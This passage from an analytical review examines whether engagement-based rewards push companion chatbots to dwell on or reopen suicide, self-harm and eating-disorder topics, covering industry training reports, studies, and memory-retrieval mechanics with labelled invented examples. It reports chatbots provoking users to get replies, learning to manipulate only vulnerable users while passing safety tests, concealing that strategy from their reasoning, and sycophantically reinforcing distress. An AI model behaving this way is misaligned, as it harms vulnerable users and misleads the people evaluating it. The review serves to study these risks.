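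Nie and colleagues do not report how much these filters miss, and they do not discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. If the filters catch most conversations on those subjects, few of them become training examples, and they can have little direct effect on the engagement reward. But a filter built to catch explicit danger may let through a long conversation about feeling worthless, which would then be used in training like any other. Blocking a message can also prevent a harmful reply without helping the person who wrote it.

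Neither Meta nor Chai reports whether its users felt better or worse. Chai's published outcomes are conversation length, retries and retention. Meta tracked far more, including refusals, preachiness, emoji and how well the chatbot kept to its character. It also measured the tone of the chatbot's replies, and the share that were positive rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8.

### Other ways of learning from users

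Another team at Meta did use a user signal directly in reinforcement learning, for the company's general assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

A signal of long-term satisfaction would have been preferable, but retention is hard to predict from a single reply, so the hearts users put on replies served as a practical substitute. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies a new user gave hearts to, the odds of that user being active in their second week were 8% higher. This is only a correlation, since people who like a chatbot from the start will probably both give hearts and come back.

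Users gave hearts to about one reply in a thousand. In a live test, giving hearts a small weight in training raised that rate by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one.

The larger weight also made the chatbot say goodbye too often, sometimes several times in a row. Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so the reward model had learned to score farewells highly. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%, and both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Training on user behaviour can push a chatbot towards ending conversations or prolonging them, depending on which behaviour the developer rewards.

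MiniMax, the maker of Talkie and Xingye, describes an approach closer to Chai's. In an undated post, *A Deep Dive into the MiniMax-M2-her*, the company says it trains its role-play model with reinforcement learning on signals such as when users ask for another reply and how long they stay. It first filters these signals to remove noise and low-quality examples, and it stops training early if the replies become less varied.

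MiniMax considers session length a much better predictor of satisfaction than number of turns, but its post does not include an explanation of how it measured satisfaction. If it inferred satisfaction from continued use, the finding would be partly circular. The company noticed that conversations often tail off after about twenty turns. It concluded that novelty drives short chats, while long-term retention depends on the user's emotional connection with the character, which it aims to deepen. This is unusually direct evidence that a company sees attachment as a means of retention. However, the post gives no figures for how the training changed engagement or how users felt.

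Before mid-2024, MiniMax relied on A/B tests, which often took a week or more. Another problem was that long-standing users were attached to the way a character talked and could dislike even a better model. The company now also tests its models in simulated conversations, with a model playing the user as well as the character. Most of the checks are for errors, such as confusing two characters or speaking on the user's behalf. But one check lowers a model's score if its replies lack "hooks" that invite an answer, so models are judged partly on keeping a conversation going before any real user has seen them.

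Researchers have also tried to learn from what users write, not only from whether they write. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used WildChat, which contains more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of user messages, the person was trying again with feedback, such as a request for more detail. The researchers had a model rewrite its earlier reply using the feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. Under Chai's main label, a message such as "that's not what I meant" would count as a success, even though the user is correcting the chatbot.

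A second method used summaries of each user's past conversations to train the model to favour replies that suited that person. An AI judge compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's original replies to decide which suited the user better. The untrained model won 38% of these comparisons, while models trained with either method won about 62% when they were also given a summary of the user's history.

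The rewriting method raised the overall score by 23.4 points when the researchers filtered out poor examples, but by only 2.5 points when they did not. Jin and colleagues note that raw feedback includes harmful requests and contradictory demands. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the content of users' feedback improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

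Neither study was designed to increase engagement, and both used conversations with general chatbots. About 85% of the WildChat users Jin and colleagues examined seemed to want a serious, professional tone. The methods could work quite differently in a companion app, where a summary of someone's past conversations might be mostly about their troubles.

### Companies that have disclosed less

Character.AI has published more about its engineering than about what it rewarded its models for in training. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) summarises a company blog post about Kaiju, the company's family of in-house models. It gives the models' sizes and the techniques that made them cheaper to train and run. It also lists supervised fine-tuning (further training on example replies) and "reinforcement learning based on user feedback" as part of the safety and alignment process, but does not explain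 what feedback the company used. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* describes Kaiju as designed for engaging conversation, then explains how it saves memory. Feedback could mean star ratings, retries, reports of offensive replies or the length of a chat, and training on each would produce quite different chatbots.

Nie and colleagues describe the methods of Character.AI and Replika as opaque. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from published accounts whether either company trained its chatbot to prolong conversations.

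## Why an engagement reward can favour harmful subjects

An engagement reward could lead a chatbot to dwell on suicide or self-harm, because the reward depends on whether people write back, regardless of the state they are in when they do. Neither Chai's nor Meta's engineers describe wanting this outcome.

### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. The reward records that a user replied, with no information about why.
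2. People in distress are more likely to answer a message that dwells on their distress than one that closes the subject or points to outside help.
3. The reward model picks up this difference from the logs and gives higher scores to messages that dwell on distress.
4. Best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning makes those messages more common.
5. The higher scores extend to messages that reopen the subject after the user has moved on.

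The first four steps would make a chatbot prolong a harmful subject, and the fifth would make it return to one. Step 1 is true by definition for a label such as Chai's, and step 4 describes what selection and training do. The other steps need evidence because they are claims about how people behave and what reward models learn from that behaviour.

### An invented example

Suppose some users of an app mention suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot can reply in two ways. A referring reply acknowledges the feeling and suggests a friend, a doctor or a helpline, after which 60% of users write again. A probing reply asks the user to explore the feeling further, and 80% write again. All numbers in this example are invented.

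If the probability of another message, *p*, stays the same after every reply, the expected number of further messages from the user is:

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance of at least one more message, the second the chance of at least two, and so on. Referring replies lead to 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 further messages on average, and probing replies to 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Raising the chance that someone answers from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore more than doubles the average number of further messages.

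Under Chai's simplest label, 80% of probing replies would count as good, compared with 60% of referring replies. The stricter label, which requires two more messages, would widen the gap, with 64% of probing replies and 36% of referring replies counting as good.

Suppose that 10% of the replies the model generates are probing and that the reward model always scores them above the rest. With best-of-N selection, the app sends a probing reply whenever at least one of the N candidates is probing, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^N.

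| Candidates per message | Probing share of replies sent | Expected further messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 34% | 2.0 |
| 16 | 81% | 3.2 |

Every row uses the same underlying model. A developer who read a random sample of that model's output would find one probing reply in ten, while users of the best-of-4 version would receive one in three.

The company's usage figures would not reveal the problem either. Best-of-4 selection lengthens these conversations by about 24%. But if they make up 1% of all conversations and would otherwise be of average length, the app-wide average rises by only about 0.25%, which is easy to miss among other changes.

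The result in this example depends on the reward model always favouring probing replies. If it favours them only slightly, so that each is one and a half times as likely to be chosen as each alternative, best-of-4 selection sends a probing reply 13% of the time and best-of-16 about 14%, barely more than with no selection. This weaker preference may be closer to practice, since Meta's preference models agreed with a single annotator only about 60% of the time.

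Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the model itself. Developers commonly maximise the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. In theory, the best solution is:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is the predicted chance that the user writes again, and β is 0.1, the share of probing replies rises from 10% to 45%. With a weaker penalty, at β = 0.05, it reaches 86%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this kind of framework to study how training on human preferences changes the frequency of one unwanted behaviour, agreeing with a user's false belief. The same mathematics would apply to probing replies.

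### From prolonging a subject to reopening it

When a chatbot chooses between four candidate replies to the same person at the same moment, an engagement reward can affect the choice only through differences between the replies. If the person would answer any of them, the reward gives no reason to choose the darkest. So an engagement reward doesn't necessarily favour distress just because distressed people write a great deal.

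A reward model can, however, score a reply highly because of the conversation's subject rather than the reply's quality, as Meta's engineers found with romantic role-play. Something similar could happen with self-harm if conversations about it run long in the logs because the people having them are lonely and awake at night. A reward model might then learn that words about self-harm predict another message.

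A user who mentioned self-harm earlier in a conversation might change the subject to an argument with a sister. If three of the candidate replies are about the sister and one asks whether the dark thoughts have come back, the reward model could score that last reply highest merely because it contains words that are common in long conversations, even if it would make this user close the app. The chatbot would then return to self-harm without increasing engagement. This is a hypothesis about reward models, and a developer could test it by changing the subject of a candidate reply and seeing how the score changes.

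*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on which subjects accompany long conversations. The researchers studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. They estimated that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative position, and more than 50% longer after one in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

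These are correlations, and a person already absorbed in a relationship with a chatbot will probably both talk about love and stay longer. The logs contain only 69 confirmed messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, too few to establish whether those subjects lengthen conversations. But a reward model trained on such logs would learn the correlations whatever their cause.

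Training that improves a single reply at a time, as Meta's does, could lead a chatbot to bring back a subject in this way. One high-scoring reply is enough, so the chatbot would not need to plan ahead.

### What BlenderBot's logs rewarded

The most direct evidence that rewarding replies changes a chatbot's tone comes from an old model, BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta put online. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used BlenderBot's public logs, which contained 3.1 million messages each from the chatbot and its users, collected between August 2022 and January 2023.

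The researchers trained separate scoring models on different proxy labels. One label marked a BlenderBot message as good if the user replied at all. Others required a reply of a certain length, or one that another program classified as positive or joyful. For each conversation, BlenderBot generated 20 candidate responses, and the scoring model picked one. A language model then checked the chosen responses for unwanted qualities, and its judgments matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. Paid annotators separately compared the new responses with the original chatbot's.

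| What counted as a good message | Controversial | Unfriendly | Comparisons won minus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot, no selection | 17% | 9% | – |
| User replied | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1 point |
| User replied with at least 20 words | 17% | 12.5% | +12 points |
| Reply was positive, with at least 5 words | 9.5% | 6% | +6.5 points |
| Reply was joyful, with at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6% | +9.5 points |

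Rewarding the chatbot for any user reply made it more controversial and less friendly, and annotators liked it no better than the original. Pang and colleagues write that this was "possibly to provoke the user into responding one more time". Rewarding it for joy in the user's replies halved the share of controversial responses, and annotators clearly preferred the resulting chatbot. Both labels came from the same logs at no extra cost, so the results differed because of the label the developer chose.

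The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of about 200 responses for each method. If so, the rise in controversial responses is just under two standard errors and the rise in unfriendly ones is about one, so either could be due to chance. The fall in responses labelled as joy is better supported, at about two and a half standard errors.

The experiment also measured only which responses the scoring model chose. No users received them, so it does not show that provocation made people write back. The researchers tried to predict the number of future messages as well but could not train an effective model. This is a practical obstacle to the whole argument, because a developer needs a model that can predict an outcome in order to reward it.

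Controversial responses are also very different from responses about suicide. The closest parallel to returning to a harmful topic may be the rise in off-topic responses, from 11.5% to 16%, when the label was whether the user replied. Pang and colleagues suspected that some of their models asked slightly irrelevant questions to keep people engaged. Changing the subject to get a reply is somewhat like returning to an earlier subject.

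Rewarding joy could also cause problems. Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that sends fewer controversial messages might avoid serious matters, including unhappy everyday events. If someone tried to talk about suicidal thoughts, the chatbot could keep changing the subject to something more cheerful.

### Training on vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when only a few users reward harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that almost always behaved well because of its safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to make its highest-rated replies more likely and its lowest-rated replies less likely, then collected new conversations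 with the updated chatbot.

In one of the four settings, called therapy-talk, a user describes a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or hurting someone. At first, every simulated user rated encouragement highly. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them, and its replies became more extreme as training continued.

The researchers then changed the users so that most preferred sound advice and only a minority still rewarded encouragement. Background notes in the conversation hinted at which kind of user the chatbot was talking to, describing some as independent and others as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and behave properly with the rest. This also happened when the notes differed in other ways and did not call anyone gullible.

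A reward based on user ratings can favour encouraging the vulnerable 2% of users even if the other 98% would rate the same replies lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by 0.7 and lowers anyone else's by the same amount. Encouraging everybody would reduce the average rating by about 0.67. But if the chatbot can tell the groups apart, encouraging only the vulnerable users raises the average by 0.014. The gain is tiny, but the other users never see those replies, so their ratings don't offset it.

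Safety tests will miss this behaviour if they don't include the cues that trigger it. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests) and toxic language.

The experiment supports steps 3 and 4 of the argument, since the training found a harmful pattern and amplified it. It supports step 2 much less, because the researchers built the simulated users to reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues consider such feedback plausible for a small minority of real people, but they ran no experiments with real users. Their reward was also a rating, which can differ from engagement. A person may keep writing to a chatbot that they would rate badly, or thank it warmly and leave.

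This setting also could not show a return to a topic, because the conversation ended after the user raised the harmful wish and the chatbot answered once. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, in exploratory experiments, the harm did not increase significantly compared with training over one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. They may be right, but the experiment provides no evidence that chatbots learn prolonged manipulation.

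The effect does not seem limited to one model. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour also rose significantly in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Two years later, Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, built a related test using Qwen3-30B, a newer open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true, and summaries of their past conversations showed whether they tended to trust AI or doubt it. The reward favoured agreeing with trusting users and giving sceptical users sensible answers.

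Biddulph and Carroll compared reinforcement learning with a method that rewrites the model's instructions to raise the reward, without changing the model itself. Both produced chatbots that treated the two groups differently. This strategy was often explicit in the rewritten instructions but rarely appeared in the written reasoning of the model trained by reinforcement learning. Many of the instructions also told the chatbot to refer sceptical users to mental health professionals, so the same instructions could lead it to give one user good care and confirm another's delusion.

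This experiment is a follow-up more than a replication. Half the test cases involved trusting users, far more than 2%, and the untrained model already agreed with delusions sometimes. In most runs, the researchers also asked the AI that rewrote the instructions to look for ways to exploit the reward. Still, the experiment is relevant to companion apps because each character already has written instructions. A developer could tune these for engagement without retraining the model, and could then at least read the resulting instructions.

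*DelusionEval* (2026) gave current commercial chatbots conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways associated with those spirals. Because the test only measures behaviour, it cannot show whether an engagement reward caused it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

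The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift, since people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

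OpenAI's checks before the release gave conflicting results. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable test results. It relied on the test results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

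Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for their New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users of the new version in the A/B test, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. In this account, user ratings helped to create a sycophantic model, and a measure of retention then helped to get it approved.

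The withdrawal did not solve the problem either. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered GG too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

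This episode shows that the basic mechanism can operate in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI added a reward based on users' reactions, and the resulting chatbot sometimes reinforced negative emotions while scoring well on usage measures. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish separate results for each, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reward contributed. The reward was also for approval rather than longer conversations. Sycophancy also differs from returning to a topic, since a sycophantic chatbot may agree with a hopeless thought whenever the user voices it but never bring it up again itself.

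### When distress drives people away

Step 2 could also be wrong in the opposite direction. A person who feels worse after every conversation may stop opening the app, and someone who has managed to think about something else may resent a reminder. If 50% of users in the invented example answered a probing reply and 60% answered a referring one, selection would favour referrals, and the same engagement reward would make the chatbot safer.

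There is some indirect evidence that people talk less to a chatbot when they dislike its behaviour. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed what they saw as sycophantic manipulation, stopped conversing with AI and used it only for practical tasks. The public reaction to GPT-4o's update was also hostile, although its test users had seemed to like it. But both cases concern flattery, and people in distress may respond differently to a chatbot that dwells on their pain.

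*When Chatbots Accommodate* provides a small piece of evidence against the idea that engagement training teaches chatbots to draw out vulnerable users. That idea predicts more questions to users at high psychological risk, but in an exploratory comparison, GPT-4.1, a general model from OpenAI, asked them fewer. However, safety training may have outweighed any such tendency, and a general model is a poor guide to how a companion app behaves.

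People will also differ, and an average can then mislead. Suppose one in five distressed users is strongly drawn to probing replies and answers each with probability 0.95, while the other four dislike them and answer each with probability 0.5. In a group of 100 such users, 59 would answer the first probing reply and 60 would answer a referral, so probing would do slightly worse if judged on that first reply.

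Returning to the harmful subject produces longer conversations on average than referrals do. The one user in five who is gripped sends an average of 19 further messages and the others send one, so the overall average is 4.6, about three times the 1.5 that referrals produce. A company that compared mean conversation lengths would see a large improvement, although four users in five were leaving sooner.

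Training data in Chai's format would also favour probing replies. The 20 gripped users would receive 400 probing replies in total, of which 380 would count as good. The other 80 users would receive 160, of which 80 would count as good. Overall, 82% of probing replies would count as good, compared with 60% of referrals, because the people who stay supply most of the examples. A reward model that could tell the two groups apart might avoid this error, but it could lead to a worse one, in which the chatbot singles out the gripped minority, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

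The result also depends on the period a company examines. Distress might prolong a conversation but make the person less likely to return the following week. Chai's tests showed that conversation length and retention can diverge even in ordinary use. Rewarding retention may therefore penalise some replies that rewarding message counts would favour. It does not guarantee safety, though, because a person can be miserable and still come back every day, and HH did well on daily returns.

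Whether asking users about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating increases or reduces engagement is an empirical question, and the answer could vary by topic and by user. Someone who wants approval for not eating may welcome a chatbot that keeps asking about it, while someone ashamed of self-harm may leave at the first question.

### The experiment still to be done

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an engagement reward makes a chatbot return to a harmful topic, though companies may have run one privately. Existing audits instead measure how badly a chatbot responds to someone vulnerable.

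*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), for example, tested Replika with simulated users who had different problems. Replika's replies were harmful most often with the persona with an eating disorder, at 26.6%, compared with 11.6% for the persona with major depression. It frequently presented disordered behaviour as responsible or disciplined. Another audit, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), scores chatbots on whether they enable self-harm, reinforce distorted beliefs or encourage risky actions. These scores don't depend on how often a chatbot reopens a subject, so one that did so constantly in a gentle tone could still do well.

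A direct test could begin with two copies of the same model, one trained with an engagement reward and one without. A simulated user would mention a harmful subject, then talk about something else for, say, ten messages. The researchers would count how often each copy brought the subject back before the user did:

return rate = conversations in which the chatbot reopens the subject ÷ conversations in which the subject has lapsed

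The comparison between copies is needed because a chatbot may return to a subject for reasons other than an engagement reward. The earlier message is still in its context, and safety training might teach it to check on somebody who has mentioned suicide. If the copy without an engagement reward returned to the subject in 15% of conversations, the same rate in the copy with the reward would count against the theory, even if individual transcripts looked alarming.

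The count would also have to separate returns that check on the user's safety from those that invite the user to describe their despair again. "You mentioned feeling unsafe earlier. Is someone with you now?" is an example of the first kind. An engagement reward would favour either kind if it drew more replies, and a clinician reading the transcripts could tell which had become more common.

Tests with simulated users could show whether the chatbot's behaviour changed, but only real people's reactions could show whether returning to the subject increases engagement. Researchers could not ethically assign people at risk to a chatbot trained to dwell on suicide, but they could search a company's existing logs for nearly identical conversations that received different replies and compare what the users did next. Best-of-N systems that generate replies with some randomness produce many such cases.

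## How chat history, memory and notifications bring a subject back

A chatbot can return to a harmful subject even if nobody has trained it to increase engagement. The subject may still be in the conversation, the product may have saved it as a memory, or a notification may mention it. An engagement reward could make each of these more likely to bring the subject back, but there is much better evidence that they do so than that a reward increases the effect.

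### The pull of earlier messages

A language model continues the text in its context, so its replies tend to resemble its earlier ones. Meta's engineers encountered this when they tried to reduce their characters' use of emojis. Developers often attribute such habits to the reward model, so the engineers removed all emojis from the text it scored. The average number of emojis in a reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had copied the habit from earlier turns in the training conversations and that training had amplified it. They now clean up those conversations too.

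The experiment does not rule out another explanation. A reward model that sees no emojis can still score bubbly wording higher, and a chatbot that writes more bubbly sentences will probably add more emojis to them. A second run without emojis in the training conversations would have helped separate the two explanations, but Nie and colleagues do not report one.

Extending the point about emojis to subjects is also an inference. After twenty messages about self-harm, a chatbot may be more likely to mention it again because the subject fills most of its context. But the user's latest message is a strong guide to what should come next, and a model that couldn't follow a change of subject would be of little use in ordinary conversation.

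The evidence that models' behaviour persists from one question to the next is firmer. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on runs of related questions and recorded, among other things, whether they refused to answer. The models refused about 90% of the time after refusing the previous question, but only about a third of the time after answering it. Sycophancy persisted less strongly than refusal, and factual errors persisted least.

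Part of this pattern could come from the order of the questions, since two similar questions in a row may both deserve a refusal. Shuffling the questions so that the topic kept changing weakened the effect, which fits either explanation. Either way, a chatbot's habits seem to affect its replies less once the conversation moves on, which is some evidence against the idea that old messages alone bring a chatbot back to self-harm.

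The most direct evidence on whether chatbots return to a subject comes from *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 general chatbots. A scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down suggestions of outside help up to ten times, then asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history. In 53.6% of the 2,550 conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help again after the user asked to change the subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this in 99.3% of its conversations and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.3%. Some of these recommendations may have come in the chatbot's immediate reply to the request, which would mean it was slow to leave the subject rather than that it returned to it.

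This behaviour looks like the result of safety training, so a chatbot that keeps coming back to suicide may be doing what its developers intended. The odds of a chatbot recommending help again were ten times as high when the user had disclosed an intention to act as when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. A chatbot that recommended help again in 30% of the passive cases would therefore do so in about 81% of the cases with intent.

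### Safeguards in long conversations

A subject that returns late in a conversation may meet weaker safeguards than it did at the start. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks the company's rules. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that have described such difficulties. It also notes that the companies' basic filters react to words about suicide or self-harm in a single message.

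The persistence of refusals suggests that once a chatbot answers one borderline message, it becomes less likely to refuse the next. A single lapse could therefore lead to others as long as the subject continues.

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested three models with simulated patients over up to 20 turns. When the patients followed a planned path of rising distress, the models that crossed a boundary took 9.2 turns on average to do so. When the patients adapted their messages to the model's replies, the average was 4.6 turns. The most common failure was false reassurance, such as a promise that the person would definitely be fine. Because the patients pressed harder as the conversation went on, the test cannot separate the effect of length from that of more difficult messages.

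In the University of Oxford study *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers to write scenarios in which a user asks for everyday help and mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They kept the conversation length the same, but the user either gave all five signs in one message or spread them over 21 turns. Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 responded as the support workers wanted in 26% to 59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3% to 6% when they were spread out. Two Claude models did better, at 68% to 97% when the signs came together and 59% to 87% when they were spread out.

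Here the chatbots failed by not returning to things the user had said earlier. The same product can therefore bring up an old disclosure at a bad moment and also miss a worrying pattern. Peart and colleagues also cite interviews in which some users said a chatbot's follow-up questions had led them back to the same worries and made the conversation hard to end.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI has used extra training and "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT connect signs of serious danger. The summaries are short notes about earlier signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats. The company reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread across separate conversations. It does not give the rates before the change, so readers cannot tell how often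 ChatGPT still fails.

GPT-5.5 did poorly in the Oxford test, even though OpenAI's across-conversation figure is for a version of the same model. Both results could be right, because OpenAI focused on acute danger, while the Oxford researchers chose signs that were not crises on their own.

An engagement reward can make all this worse even if it does not favour harmful subjects. If it lengthens conversations in general, as Chai's did, more people will reach the point where safeguards are weaker.

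### How a stored disclosure resurfaces

After a chat ends, a subject can come back only if the user raises it or the product supplies it. Persistent memory commonly works in four steps:

1. A model reads the conversation and writes short notes about the user.
2. Software converts each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it with the date.
3. When the user next writes, the software converts the new message in the same way and picks out the notes that match it best.
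4. The software adds those notes to the context, and the model writes its reply.

Developers often measure the match between two embeddings, **a** and **b**, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Some systems also factor in a memory's age or importance. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) mentions MemoryBank, a system for companion chatbots that uses both to decide how long to keep a memory.

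Suppose a user called Lena tells a companion character one night that she has been hurting herself since a break-up. Three weeks later, she is feeling better and asks the character to help her plan a quiet weekend alone by the sea. The software scores the notes it has stored about her and retrieves the two with the highest scores. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Stored note | Similarity | Importance | Total |
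|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys long walks | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Reads detective novels | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Has been hurting herself since the break-up | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| Is allergic to nuts | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.70 |

If the software ranked memories by similarity alone, it would retrieve the walks and the novels. When it also counts importance, it ranks the self-harm first. The developer may have had a good reason to include importance, since a companion that forgets a nut allergy could recommend the wrong restaurant. But a fact that is important in general can still not belong in a conversation about the seaside.

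The character might now suggest some coastal walks and add that it worries about Lena hurting herself when she is alone. She answers that she would rather not talk about it. When the software summarises this chat, it may save a new note, with the new date, that she discussed self-harm, even though it was the character that brought up the subject, from a three-week-old memory.

### What researchers have found about memory

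*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which examined real ChatGPT logs and memories, found that ChatGPT saved health details from users' conversations without being asked. Many of those users thought of the exchange as a one-off consultation.

*HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models bring up sensitive details that a user disclosed earlier. It pairs each of 2,400 harmless requests with an invented history that includes one sensitive disclosure. An AI judge scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how much it uses earlier information that the user did not ask it to use.

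| Model | No memory | Full history | Three retrieval systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 11.2 | 8.9 to 26.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 70.9 | 51.3 to 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.1 | 83.0 | 57.4 to 79.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 | 82.2 | 69.7 to 81.4 |

These scores measure how strongly the replies drew on the past, not the percentage of replies that mentioned the disclosure. The standard was also deliberately strict, and many users would welcome some of the replies it penalises. Even so, three of the four models drew heavily on personal history when answering people who hadn't invited it, and none had instructions to increase engagement.

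The retrieval systems supplied the marked disclosure in only 23% to 30% of cases, but most scores stayed high because other stored notes covered related subjects. For someone like Lena, deleting the note about self-harm might leave another that mentions how bad she felt in March. The models also responded strongly to an added one-sentence instruction to show restraint. Much of the problem may therefore arise because developers give models no rule about when to use a memory.

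A chatbot that mentions a remembered detail can also prompt the user to say more. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that users in simulated conversations revealed more specific personal details to a chatbot with memory than to one without. Removing only the mentions of remembered details from the chatbot's replies eliminated most of the effect on the user's next message. The system saved the user's reaction for the next session, as in Lena's case.

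This finding suggests how an engagement reward could strengthen memory's effect. If replies that mention something personal draw more answers from users, training on a label such as Chai's will make such replies more common. But simulated users may be more forthcoming than real ones, and nobody outside the companies knows whether mentioning a painful memory has the same effect as mentioning a harmless one.

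In one study of real people, however, a chatbot with memory asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the weeks passed. Chu and colleagues analysed weekly conversations between 110 participants and GPT-4.1 over four weeks, with persistent memory switched on. When users' distress came from within rather than from an outside event, the chatbot increasingly set boundaries or referred them to outside help. The study had no comparison group without memory, though, and Replika, which the researchers studied through donated transcripts, consistently asked follow-up questions.

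Users describe both good and bad uses of memory. One participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) was intrigued when an assistant remembered a wheelchair and suggested accessible ideas, while another expected to be put off by a reminder unrelated to the conversation. Guo and colleagues interviewed eight people about companions' memories. One described a companion that brought up details of a painful experience and kept steering the conversation back to it despite attempts to move on. Another had started a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of it. These are a few people's recollections, so they show that unwanted returns happen but not how often.

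People also want different controls. One of Guo and colleagues' participants wanted the chatbot to ask before using a memory, while others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it had stored. Deleting memories might not remove everything, since a product can keep more than one kind. OpenAI, for example, keeps its safety summaries apart from ChatGPT's general memory, holds them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but OpenAI does not mention eating disorders.

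### Messages that arrive before the user writes

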